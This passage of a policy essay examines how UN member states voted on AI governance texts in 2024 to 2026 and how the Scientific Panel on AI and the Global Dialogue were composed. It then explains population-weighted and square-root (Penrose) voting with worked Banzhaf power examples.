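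Large states have a different complaint, that only a handful of the 193 members would have to carry out a decision about advanced AI. The United States has most of the leading developers but only one vote. If it had to obey the Assembly, states with no AI industry to lose could order it to halt a project. The founders of the UN avoided this problem by leaving binding orders to the Security Council, where the strongest states of 1945 hold vetoes. Equal votes have lasted for eighty years partly because so little depends on them, and governments would probably not keep them unchanged in a body that could license or stop frontier AI.

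### Who has no vote

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those used to train frontier AI, but has no vote in the Assembly. Its population of 23 million is larger than that of about 130 member states. In 1971 the Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing and removed Taiwan's representatives from the UN. Formally, Beijing now speaks for Taiwan, although Taiwan's inhabitants have never lived under its government and elect their own.

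A new member needs a recommendation from the Security Council and then a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. Each permanent member of the Council has only one vote in the Assembly, but it can block new members by vetoing the recommendation. China could veto an application from Taiwan, and the United States vetoed a Palestinian one in April 2024.

As an observer in the Assembly, Palestine may speak and propose texts but not vote. Even attending can be difficult, because the UN meets in New York. In September 2026, American visa restrictions prevented the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, from travelling there for the second year running, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). In September 2025, the Assembly had to vote on how Palestine would take part in that year's session, according to a UN list of resolutions.

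The European Union has no vote either, but each of its 27 members does. Together they hold 14 per cent of the Assembly's votes and have about 5 per cent of the world's people, while India has one vote and three times their combined population. On AI, one member usually speaks for all 27.

### What states agreed on without a vote

Between March 2024 and August 2025 the Assembly adopted four texts on civilian AI, all without a vote. The United States initiated the first, resolution 78/265, and Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that more than 120 other members backed it. In it the Assembly promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would help development, and asked that human rights be respected from a system's design through to its use.

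China was one of the American resolution's co-sponsors, which numbered 123 by the Morning Star's count. In July 2024 the United States in turn supported resolution 78/311, a Chinese initiative to help developing countries build their own AI capabilities. The resolution called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, language that China could cite against American controls on chip exports and that the United States could regard as harmless.

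Within four months, the two rivals had endorsed each other's resolutions. This was a diplomatic success, but an easy one, because neither resolution created a body, banned anything or required either country to change what it was doing.

The Global Digital Compact of September 2024 went further: in it, states decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The Compact was an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future, and consensus on the Pact nearly failed. Russia, with a few allies including Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua, tried at the last moment to add a clause against UN interference in matters within states' domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Minutes later, members adopted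 the Pact without a vote, so the Compact is recorded as a consensus decision despite the earlier vote on the amendment.

Spain and Costa Rica guided member states' negotiations from January to August 2025 on how the panel and the dialogue would work. An early draft provided for the dialogue to produce a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, but states could not agree on that. The next draft had them negotiate a declaration of "common understandings" on priorities instead. The final text provides for neither. According to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, by CADE, a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy, the dialogue's results became only an input to a later review of the Compact and to further discussions.

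Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that in June 2025 negotiators also narrowed the subject, adding an explicit statement that the text dealt only with non-military AI. They provided no new money, asking the UN Secretary-General to support both bodies from existing resources.

The president of the Assembly then submitted the finished draft, so the members did not have to argue over whose initiative it was. The draft went to the plenary without passing through a committee, and the members adopted it on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

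Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, told the Assembly that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations. It warned others not to mistake this for giving up the group's priorities, especially help with building capacity and a real part in AI governance. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus and stressed the panel's scientific independence. The United States did not ask for a vote on AI, but according to the UN account, it demanded a recorded vote that same morning on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

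The 2025 consensus on a panel and a dialogue was therefore a real achievement, but states reached it by removing most of what would have let either one commit a government to anything.

### The vote on the Scientific Panel

Six months later the United States did ask for a vote, on appointing the 40 experts the Secretary-General had recommended for the Scientific Panel. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

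The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. This was mostly an objection to the UN having any role in AI, so choosing different experts would not have resolved it.

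Others gave quite different reasons, which the UN summary of the meeting records:

| Speaker | Position on 12 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China | Regretted that anyone had called a vote, and wanted developing countries fairly included in AI governance |
| Cyprus, for the European Union and others | Welcomed the panel and asked its members to protect its independence, which its legitimacy would depend on |
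| Ukraine | Supported the panel, but abstained because of an expert whom Russia had nominated |
| China | Wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue |
| United Kingdom | Urged the experts to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreement |
| Mexico | Praised the balance of the list and regretted a vote on the list as a whole |

Ukraine was one of the countries on whose behalf Cyprus welcomed the panel, but it objected to one of the 40 people on the list. It said he had close links with Russian state institutions and helped to run a leading state-owned bank. The General Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could only accept him, reject all 40 or abstain. A vote on each name would have let Ukraine vote against him alone, but it would also have given every government 40 chances to keep out an expert it disliked.

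Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) described the vote as overwhelming. It was, among those who voted yes or no: 98 per cent of them were in favour. The 117 states were 61 per cent of the membership, however, because 72 members neither voted nor abstained. An absent state may have lost its vote over unpaid dues, may have a small mission with nobody to spare, or may prefer not to annoy Washington, and the count gives no way to tell these apart. (At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid off enough of their debts to stay clear of Article 19.)

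The vote did not stop the 40 experts from taking up their posts, but it put American opposition on the record, which the consensus in August had not done. The United States, the country with the most influence over frontier AI, had said publicly that it did not accept the UN's role, and the panel's supporters had no means of making it cooperate.

### Russia's draft on AI governance

The second division was over a draft resolution on AI governance that Russia put to the Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters, in the autumn of 2026. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) in the Russian daily Коммерсантъ. People in all five countries lack a realistic way to vote their government out.

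Much of the draft could have appeared in the 2024 texts. Its 13 paragraphs called for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, technology transfer, linguistic diversity and narrower digital divides, and left out military uses. The more contentious parts concerned "digital sovereignty" and the UN's role. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, says the draft is meant to have governments take stock of the first year of the panel and the dialogue, and confirm the UN's central coordinating role.

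During the talks, other states accused Russia of starting a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the dialogue co-chairs' summary, and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Russia's deputy envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, said that his delegation had removed the most difficult passages. The cuts did not produce consensus, and in late November the committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57.

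Reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes, citing the UN press release "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade", gives 47. It gives the same figure for a trade text at the same meeting, so it may have copied the number by mistake. Коммерсантъ, РАПСИ and other Russian outlets give 42, though they all seem to rely on Russian diplomats or on one another. The lower figure looks more likely. Abstentions do not count, so the result is the same with either figure.

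The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. On the EU's behalf, Ireland objected that the text was out of line with a previous commitment and tried to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had debated the issues there. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote itself proved there was no consensus. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against it.

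China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar were among those in favour, according to *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) in Парламентская газета, the Russian parliament's newspaper. Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful part in creating AI and setting its rules. Mexico voted yes but asked everyone to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second dialogue. The lack of money was predictable, because the 2025 bargain had created the dialogue without funding it.

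Chumakov called the result a victory for countries that want to build a digital future "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations", as translated in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also claimed that Western governments had opposed help for developing countries, but the reasons those governments gave in the committee were mostly about procedure. The votes also fit poorly with his picture of the West against everyone else. If all 27 EU members followed Ireland, they cast nearly half of the 57 votes against. But the 79 votes in favour were far fewer than the number of developing countries in the UN, and a text on trade and development won 134 votes on the same day. Dozens of the states that Russia said it was speaking for did not vote for its draft.

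### Why agreement gave way to votes

Judging by this record, states seem to agree about AI in general but divide when authority is at stake. No state opposed trustworthy AI in 2024. In 2025, states could agree on the panel and the dialogue only after dropping the negotiated declaration. The United States then opposed the naming of the panel's members, and the committee split over an attempt to have governments pronounce on the dialogue's first results.

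Another explanation for part of it is that the United States changed its policy on the UN as a whole and now demands votes on texts that used to pass without one. The Second Committee approved 13 texts at the meeting in late November, including the AI draft, and 12 went to a recorded vote. One of the 12 was a text on sand and dust storms that the United States opposed because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that nine of the previous day's 12 drafts had also gone to a vote. A recorded vote on AI in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of disagreement about AI.

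The American change is clearest on military AI, because the resolution's text stayed much the same. The United States voted for a resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024, but joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a similar one in 2025. It said the 2025 resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That year it also opposed a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons. Recorded votes are also the norm on disarmament, whatever the technology. The UN reported that the committee responsible for disarmament held them on 49 of its 63 texts in 2025.

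The number of votes against a text is a better measure of opposition than the fact that a vote was held. Three states voted against the sandstorm text, three against the trade text, and two against the Scientific Panel. The Russian draft had 57 votes against it, and the American change of policy can explain at most one of them.

Russia's sponsorship might explain many of the votes against. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have had strong reasons not to hand Moscow a diplomatic success, and few would admit in a debate on AI that this was why they voted no. But the objections they raised closely match the 2025 dispute, when the difficult question was also whether governments should negotiate conclusions about AI governance or keep the dialogue as a discussion. Canada's and Mexico's remarks about procedure and mandates also concern who gets to decide. The same text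 proposed by Brazil, say, would probably have drawn fewer votes against it but still failed to get consensus.

One state, one vote has been good enough for the Assembly's declarations of principle and for appointing advisers, where a state that disagrees loses little. The Assembly has not attempted to prohibit a type of AI or to rule on a particular project. The November vote suggests that either would be hard, since even a non-binding draft won the support of only 41 per cent of the members.

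The plenary is due to take up the Russian draft in December 2026. It has the same member states as the committee, so it usually confirms what the committee has approved, though not always promptly. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* describes how the plenary postponed a large batch of committee texts in December 2025 after hours of procedural objections. If the vote is again 79 to 57, the draft will become a General Assembly resolution with the same formal status as the 2024 resolution on trustworthy AI, which no state opposed.

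## Who sits on the UN's AI panel and who attends its AI dialogue

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in a single resolution in August 2025. Experts are appointed to the Panel, while governments, companies and civil groups join the Dialogue by attending. Both bodies represent people without counting votes, so disputes about them are mostly over who picks the experts, who can afford to attend, and what the bodies' conclusions are useful for.

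### How the UN chose 40 experts

The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to publish criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 people for the panel, whom the Assembly would appoint for three years. The criteria were outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. Officials had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, but governments could not fill any seats themselves. No more than two members could share a nationality or employer, and UN staff could not serve.

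Applications to the Panel opened on 25 September 2025 and closed on 31 October. The post is unpaid and candidates had to apply in English, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. Both conditions favour people with a salary from a university or a company. Even so, the Panel received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel.

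*Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* names three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended 40 people, about one applicant in 65, and the Assembly appointed them all in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2.

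The Assembly had no more candidates than seats to fill, so the UN's own offices made the real selection. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel, Newsday reported. The United States objected to the Panel on much broader grounds, but this complaint has some merit. The resolution sets no regional quotas and no method for ranking candidates, so outsiders have no standard for checking why one applicant was chosen over another.

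Candidates also had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the Panel's first report included no declarations of its members' interests. They point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database. (Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the Panel.)

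Governments had disagreed about how much control to keep over the Panel. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to help guide the Panel's administration and to have a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, and they largely got their way.

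The alternative was something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This gives every state a say in the summary, but an assessment takes six or seven years. The AI Panel published its first report about four months after its first meeting. A report on AI that took six years would describe systems that nobody used any more, so excluding governments from the drafting was probably the right choice, even though it left most developing countries with less influence than they wanted.

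### Where the members come from

The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the Panel's 40 members, who have 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 156 UN member states have none. The table compares each region's share of the Panel with its share of UN member states and of the world's population, using the UN's 2025 population estimates.

| UN regional group | Panel members | Share of the Panel | Share of UN member states | Share of the world's people |
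|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% | 19% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% | 57% |
| Eastern European | 3 | 7.5% | 12% | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% | 8% |
| Western European and Others | 15 | 37.5% | 15% | 12% |

The Western group's share of the Panel is about three times its share of the world's population. The group here includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. It has one member for every 63 million inhabitants, while Asia and the Pacific has one for every 470 million. Africa's share of the Panel is close to its share of the population but well below its share of states.

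Under the nationality limit, the Panel's seats cannot be distributed in proportion to the world's population. India and China would each get seven of the 40 seats in a proportional distribution, but the limit is two per nationality. India has one member, the same as Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 people.

Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. Four of the eight Africans hold university posts in Europe or North America, and the Iranian member teaches at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. Six non-American members have posts at American universities. The table therefore probably overstates how many members deal daily with the power cuts and missing data that limit AI in poor countries, though a Nigerian professor in Canada may still understand Nigeria's needs very well.

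By Oweke's count, four members have their main jobs at big American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce). The limit of two members per employer stops any one company from dominating the Panel, but it does not limit how many members come from the industry as a whole. The Panel is most balanced by gender, with 19 women and 21 men.

### What "personal capacity" means

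The Panel's members serve "in their personal capacity", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This protects a scientist whose government would prefer a different finding. It also means that the public in a member's country cannot instruct or dismiss that member, so the United Nations says the Panel does not represent any country or group of countries.

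Regional balance gives the Panel what is sometimes called descriptive representation, meaning that its members resemble the people affected in some respects but have not been authorised to act for them. This is valuable in an advisory body because different people notice different problems. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A panel drawn from a few rich countries could easily have missed this error.

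The choice of members also affects which subjects get attention. Tucker and colleagues note that the report gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the Panel's best-known members study, without explaining how the Panel ranked its topics. Those risks may well deserve the prominence, but governments cannot tell whether the Panel ranked them highly because of the evidence or because of who its members are.

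Readers also cannot see who disagreed. The report presents a "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to set out competing views where its members differ, which would be more useful to governments than a text that leaves out their disagreements. It would also let readers see whether members from Africa, for example, reached different conclusions.

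The Panel's funding is another concern. The Assembly provided no new funds, so the Panel depended on contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology industry. The report lists these donors but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of improper influence, and they suggest pooling the contributions so that no donor funds a particular piece of work.

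According to the report, American sites had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, and Chinese sites had 15 per cent. The report also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Their governments can attend every meeting and still have to rely on a company's claims about what its system can do. Independent scientific advice would help them more than an extra vote.

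Brookings reported that at the Dialogue in July, the Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Their position is also right as a matter of representation, because expertise alone does not entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear.

### Who came to Geneva

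The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could attend, and delegations from 163 countries did, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the same figure, along with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Brookings, however, wrote as if all 193 member states had attended.

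Other sources reported higher numbers. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries, and FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from a German political foundation, gives similar figures. The higher and lower country counts may both be right, since a company or charity can send someone from a country whose government sent nobody. The lower count better measures how many governments took part, and it is still well above the number that took part in the February vote on the Panel.

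Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system to govern AI. The Panel presented its report, and sessions followed on AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety and human rights. The UN invited both states and other groups to co-chair the thematic discussions. Rebecca Finlay of the nonprofit Partnership on AI was one of the co-chairs.

The United States sent a low-level representative to the Dialogue, although *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) refers to "the absence of the United States". Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, gave a speech about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. The US government had already called the Dialogue an overreach by the UN, so her presence did not mean that it accepted the forum's authority.

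China had voted for the Panel and backed the Dialogue, but it had also proposed an organisation of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai, where it is likely to have its headquarters. In June the United States had gathered 34 other countries behind a joint statement on AI in Washington. The two countries whose cooperation matters most were each putting effort into groups they could lead, so their attendance in Geneva is weak evidence of whether they would accept a decision made there.

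### Companies, civil groups and the people who stayed at home

The UN consulted for six months before the meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to Aneja and Gupta of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab. They also welcomed the choice of co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, two small countries that are not among the usual powerful Western states.

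The submissions suggest that governments and other groups want different things. Brookings reported that governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. The respondents were self-selected, so this does not prove that governments misrepresent their citizens. A ministry in a poor country may be right that its people need computing power and training before anything else. But a forum limited to governments would have missed the disagreement.

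A large AI company and a small charity could both register for the Dialogue, but large companies also had other ways to reach political leaders. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were among those invited to a working lunch with G7 leaders in France in June. The day after the Dialogue closed, a new commission set up under the ITU held its first meeting, also in Geneva. Its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Open registration does not offset this extra access. Aneja and Gupta write that bringing everyone into one room does not remove the hierarchies between them.

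Attendance also costs money. The resolution only encourages donors to pay for travel from developing countries, so a poor government or a village organisation may need a donor to attend. Aneja and Gupta propose regular regional meetings with their own resources and a mandate to help set the Dialogue's priorities. These meetings would probably help people who cannot travel more than a larger venue in Geneva would.

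### What the co-chairs could write down

The Assembly gave the two co-chairs the job of choosing the main topics and drafting a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" they reported: AI holds promise if countries build capacity and weigh its risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills need investment; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

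Hardly anyone would object to the four areas of convergence. They are the co-chairs' own observations, so a state that disagreed had no text to vote against. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes civil society groups' request that the summary include prohibitions on, among other things, biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and manipulative AI design. None of the four areas contains a prohibition. The groups were able to make their case, but the Dialogue gave them no way to require a response.

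Aneja and Gupta consider this the main weakness. They argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms, and that the UN has no means of turning another discussion into enforceable commitments. They also found that the Dialogue and the Panel's report rarely identified who was responsible for those harms. Some people at a Brookings discussion later in July likewise thought the Dialogue had stayed abstract. Others saw it as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance.

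The organisers argue that the Dialogue lets governments and other groups discuss AI together using the same scientific evidence. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms* calls it "an inclusive platform". The argument has merit, because a country with no AI industry can find allies there and hear objections to a proposal before larger states have settled it among themselves. Governments can also let almost anyone attend, because little depends on who does.

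The Dialogue could not stay this open if it could vote on whether to halt a training project. A company could register hundreds of sympathetic participants, and governments would soon demand a fixed list of members and a rule for counting their votes. The Panel would face similar pressure if a finding of danger automatically stopped a project. Every government would then care intensely about which 40 people sat on it, as Ukraine already did about one of them, and members who answer to nobody would seem much less suitable. Both bodies can improve a world-level decision by supplying evidence and widening the range of people heard, but neither has the authority to make one.

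The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be a little closer to a negotiation. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also consult governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Companies and civil society groups may contribute, but the agreement will be among governments. When the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, it may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

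## Weighting votes by population

If people should count equally wherever they live, the obvious rule is to give each state votes in proportion to its population. Within one country, officials can avoid weighting votes by drawing districts of equal population. Sovereign states are unlikely to accept being divided this way, as *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021) points out. India and Tuvalu would therefore each send one delegate to a world assembly on AI, and someone would have to decide how many votes each delegate casts. But proportional votes can leave some countries with no influence.

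### Three states and their winning coalitions

In a hypothetical assembly of three states, A has 9 million people, B has 4 million and C has 1 million. Each state sends one delegate, who casts all its votes the same way.

With one vote per million people, there are 14 votes, and 8 make a majority. A has 9, so it decides every question alone, and the votes of B and C never affect the result, even though together they hold 36 per cent of the total.

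Square-root weighting gives the three states 3, 2 and 1 votes, the square roots of 9, 4 and 1. A majority is now 4 of the 6 votes, so A needs at least one other state to win. The table lists every possible coalition under both rules, and again with a threshold of 5. The letters in brackets are the members without whom a winning coalition would no longer win.

| Coalition | Votes 9, 4, 1; threshold 8 | Votes 3, 2, 1; threshold 4 | Votes 3, 2, 1; threshold 5 |
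|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, wins (A) | 3, loses | 3, loses |
| B | 4, loses | 2, loses | 2, loses |
| C | 1, loses | 1, loses | 1, loses |
| A and B | 13, wins (A) | 5, wins (A, B) | 5, wins (A, B) |
| A and C | 10, wins (A) | 4, wins (A, C) | 4, loses |
| B and C | 5, loses | 3, loses | 3, loses |
| A, B and C | 14, wins (A) | 6, wins (A) | 6, wins (A, B) |
| **Banzhaf shares of A, B, C** | **100%, 0%, 0%** | **60%, 20%, 20%** | **50%, 50%, 0%** |

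A voter's Banzhaf index is the number of times its letter appears in brackets, divided by the total for all voters. In the middle column, A appears in brackets three times and B and C once each, so A has three-fifths of the voting power and B and C have one-fifth each.

*Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2012) gives a shortcut for larger bodies. It subtracts the number of winning coalitions without a member from the number with that member, then divides by the number of ways the other members can vote. The result is the chance that the member's vote changes the outcome if every combination of votes is equally likely. Here the other members can vote in four ways, so A's chance is (3 − 0)/4, or three in four, and B and C each have a chance of (2 − 1)/4, or one in four.

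B has twice as many votes as C, but with a threshold of 4 they have the same power. With a threshold of 5, B is as powerful as A, and C has no power despite having a sixth of the votes. The threshold can also cancel the effect of choosing different weights. If the proportional scheme required 10 votes instead of 8, A would need either B or C, and the winning coalitions would be the same as with votes of 3, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 4.

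A country can have votes but no voting power, as Luxembourg did from 1958 to 1972 in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union (EU). France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 votes. The other members' votes always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg's vote could never raise the total from 11 to 12 and change the outcome. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, note that Luxembourg looked over-represented, with a quarter of Germany's votes and about a two-hundredth of its population.

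### Penrose's square-root law

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, proposed the square-root rule in 1946 for the UN General Assembly. According to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (Machover, 2007), Penrose hoped, like many people at the time, that the UN would grow into a kind of federal world government. The Cold War ended that hope, and researchers forgot the theory. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented its basic idea in 1965, which is why the index is named after him.

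Penrose first considered voting within a single state. Suppose an odd number of people vote yes or no, each equally likely to vote either way and independently of the others. As with a state's vote in the Assembly, one person's vote changes the result only if the others split evenly. With three voters, the other two split half the time. With five voters, the other four can vote in 16 ways, 6 of which are ties, so the chance of a tie is 37.5 per cent. With 101 voters, it is about 8 per cent.

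In general, the chance is the number of ways to choose half of the other N − 1 voters, divided by 2 to the power N − 1. For large N, a standard approximation for factorials turns this into

chance of deciding the vote ≈ √(2/(πN)).

If each voter is equally likely to choose either of two options, independently of the others, the chance that one vote is decisive is about 1 in 1,250 among a million voters and 1 in 12,500 among a hundred million. Making the electorate a hundred times larger therefore makes each voter only ten times less likely to decide the outcome.

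A citizen affects the world assembly only if their vote changes what their state's delegate does and the delegate's vote changes what the assembly does. The chance of both is the product of the two chances. The first shrinks with the square root of the state's population, so the second must grow with the square root for citizens everywhere to have the same influence. Power proportional to population would overcompensate people in large states. If one state has 100 times the population of another, its citizens are a tenth as likely to change their delegate's vote, but the delegate would have 100 times the power.

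The law concerns voting power, but a designer can only assign votes. In the three-state assembly with a threshold of 4, a citizen of A and a citizen of C each have about 1 chance in 5,000 of deciding the outcome, while a citizen of B has 1 in 10,000. No choice of votes would give the three states power in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, because three members can form only a few different sets of winning coalitions. The fit is much better in larger bodies, and Machover estimates that it becomes good at roughly 15 members.

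### Finding the threshold

If each member's votes are proportional to the square root of its population, its power is too, provided there are enough members and the threshold is right. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007) explain why in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*. If all members vote at random, the total number of yes votes follows a bell curve centred on half of all votes. A member's power is the chance that the others' yes votes fall short of the threshold by no more than that member's votes. This chance is the area of a slice under the curve, as wide as the member's voting weight. If the threshold is one standard deviation above the centre, the curve there is almost a straight line, so a slice twice as wide has about twice the area, and power is nearly proportional to votes. At other thresholds the curve bends more, and large members get more or less power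 than their share of the votes.

That gives a formula for the best threshold:

q = ½ × (1 + √(total population) / (sum of the square roots of each state's population)).

In their 2012 paper Życzkowski and Słomczyński averaged this over random distributions of population and got a version that depends only on the number of members, M:

q ≈ ½ + 1/√(πM).

For the 27 members that the EU had in 2010, the short formula gives 60.9 per cent and the full one 61.6. For the UN's 193 members, the short formula gives 54.1 per cent. The full formula, using the UN's population estimates for 2025, gives about 55.5 per cent because India and China are so much larger than the rest. It would give 53.6 if all 193 states were the same size. The method needs every state to be small compared with the total. India has 18 per cent of the world's people, but Germany had about the same share of the EU's in 2004 and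 the method worked well there.

Machover finds that for 27 members any threshold between 55 and 69 per cent works almost as well as the exact figure, and he advises campaigners for the square root not to insist on a precise number. With 193 members the bell curve is about half as wide, so the equivalent range is roughly 52 to 59 per cent. The UN's usual two-thirds threshold is well above that range and, by the same approximation, would give India roughly half as much power per vote as a small state.

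A high threshold also makes decisions rare. If states voted at random, a proposal would have about a 16 per cent chance of passing at the best threshold and about a 1 in 900 chance at two-thirds. Real proposals pass more often because diplomats negotiate before they vote, but the comparison gives an idea of how much harder it would be to reach two-thirds.

Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, choose the threshold quite differently. They look for the rule that gives people the most of what they want overall, and they find that votes and threshold can be set separately. The threshold should depend on how much more the opponents of a change stand to lose than its supporters stand to gain. If opponents stand to lose twice as much, it should be two-thirds, and if they stand to lose three times as much, three-quarters. Opponents of letting a company train a dangerous system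 might fear losing ten times what supporters would gain, which would put the threshold at 91 per cent. This seems a better guide for risky decisions than matching power to votes, but power will no longer follow the square root of population.

### What 193 states would get

The next table applies the three rules to the UN's members, using the same population estimates.

| Share of all votes | One state, one vote | Square-root votes | Proportional votes |
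|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.5% | 4.6% | 17.9% |
| China | 0.5% | 4.5% | 17.3% |
| United States | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Tuvalu | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Seven most populous states | 3.6% | 19% | 52% |
| The 27 EU members | 14% | 11% | 5.5% |
| The 97 least populous states | 50.3% | 17% | 3.5% |

Square-root voting reduces the imbalance of the present Assembly but does not remove it. With a threshold of 55.5 per cent, the least populous states that could pass a decision together have about 24 per cent of the world's people. That is seven times the 3.4 per cent that is enough under one state, one vote. It is still well short of half, so square-root voting fails the test of equality of persons, which proportional voting passes automatically.

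Another weakness is that the square root favours people who live in many states over people who live in one. As the EU row shows, the EU's members would together have more than twice India's votes, with less than a third of its population. A country that split into two equal halves would gain 41 per cent more votes in total, and two equal countries that merged would lose 29 per cent of theirs. Defenders can reply that the EU's governments are free to disagree with one another, as Penrose's method assumes, but at the UN those governments usually take a common position on AI.

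Somebody would also have to decide whether to count residents or citizens. Nearly nine in ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, so counting only citizens would cut its square-root votes by about two-thirds. A government might also inflate its census count, but it would gain less than under proportional votes, because claiming 10 per cent more people would yield only about 5 per cent more votes.

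### How the idea fared in the European Union

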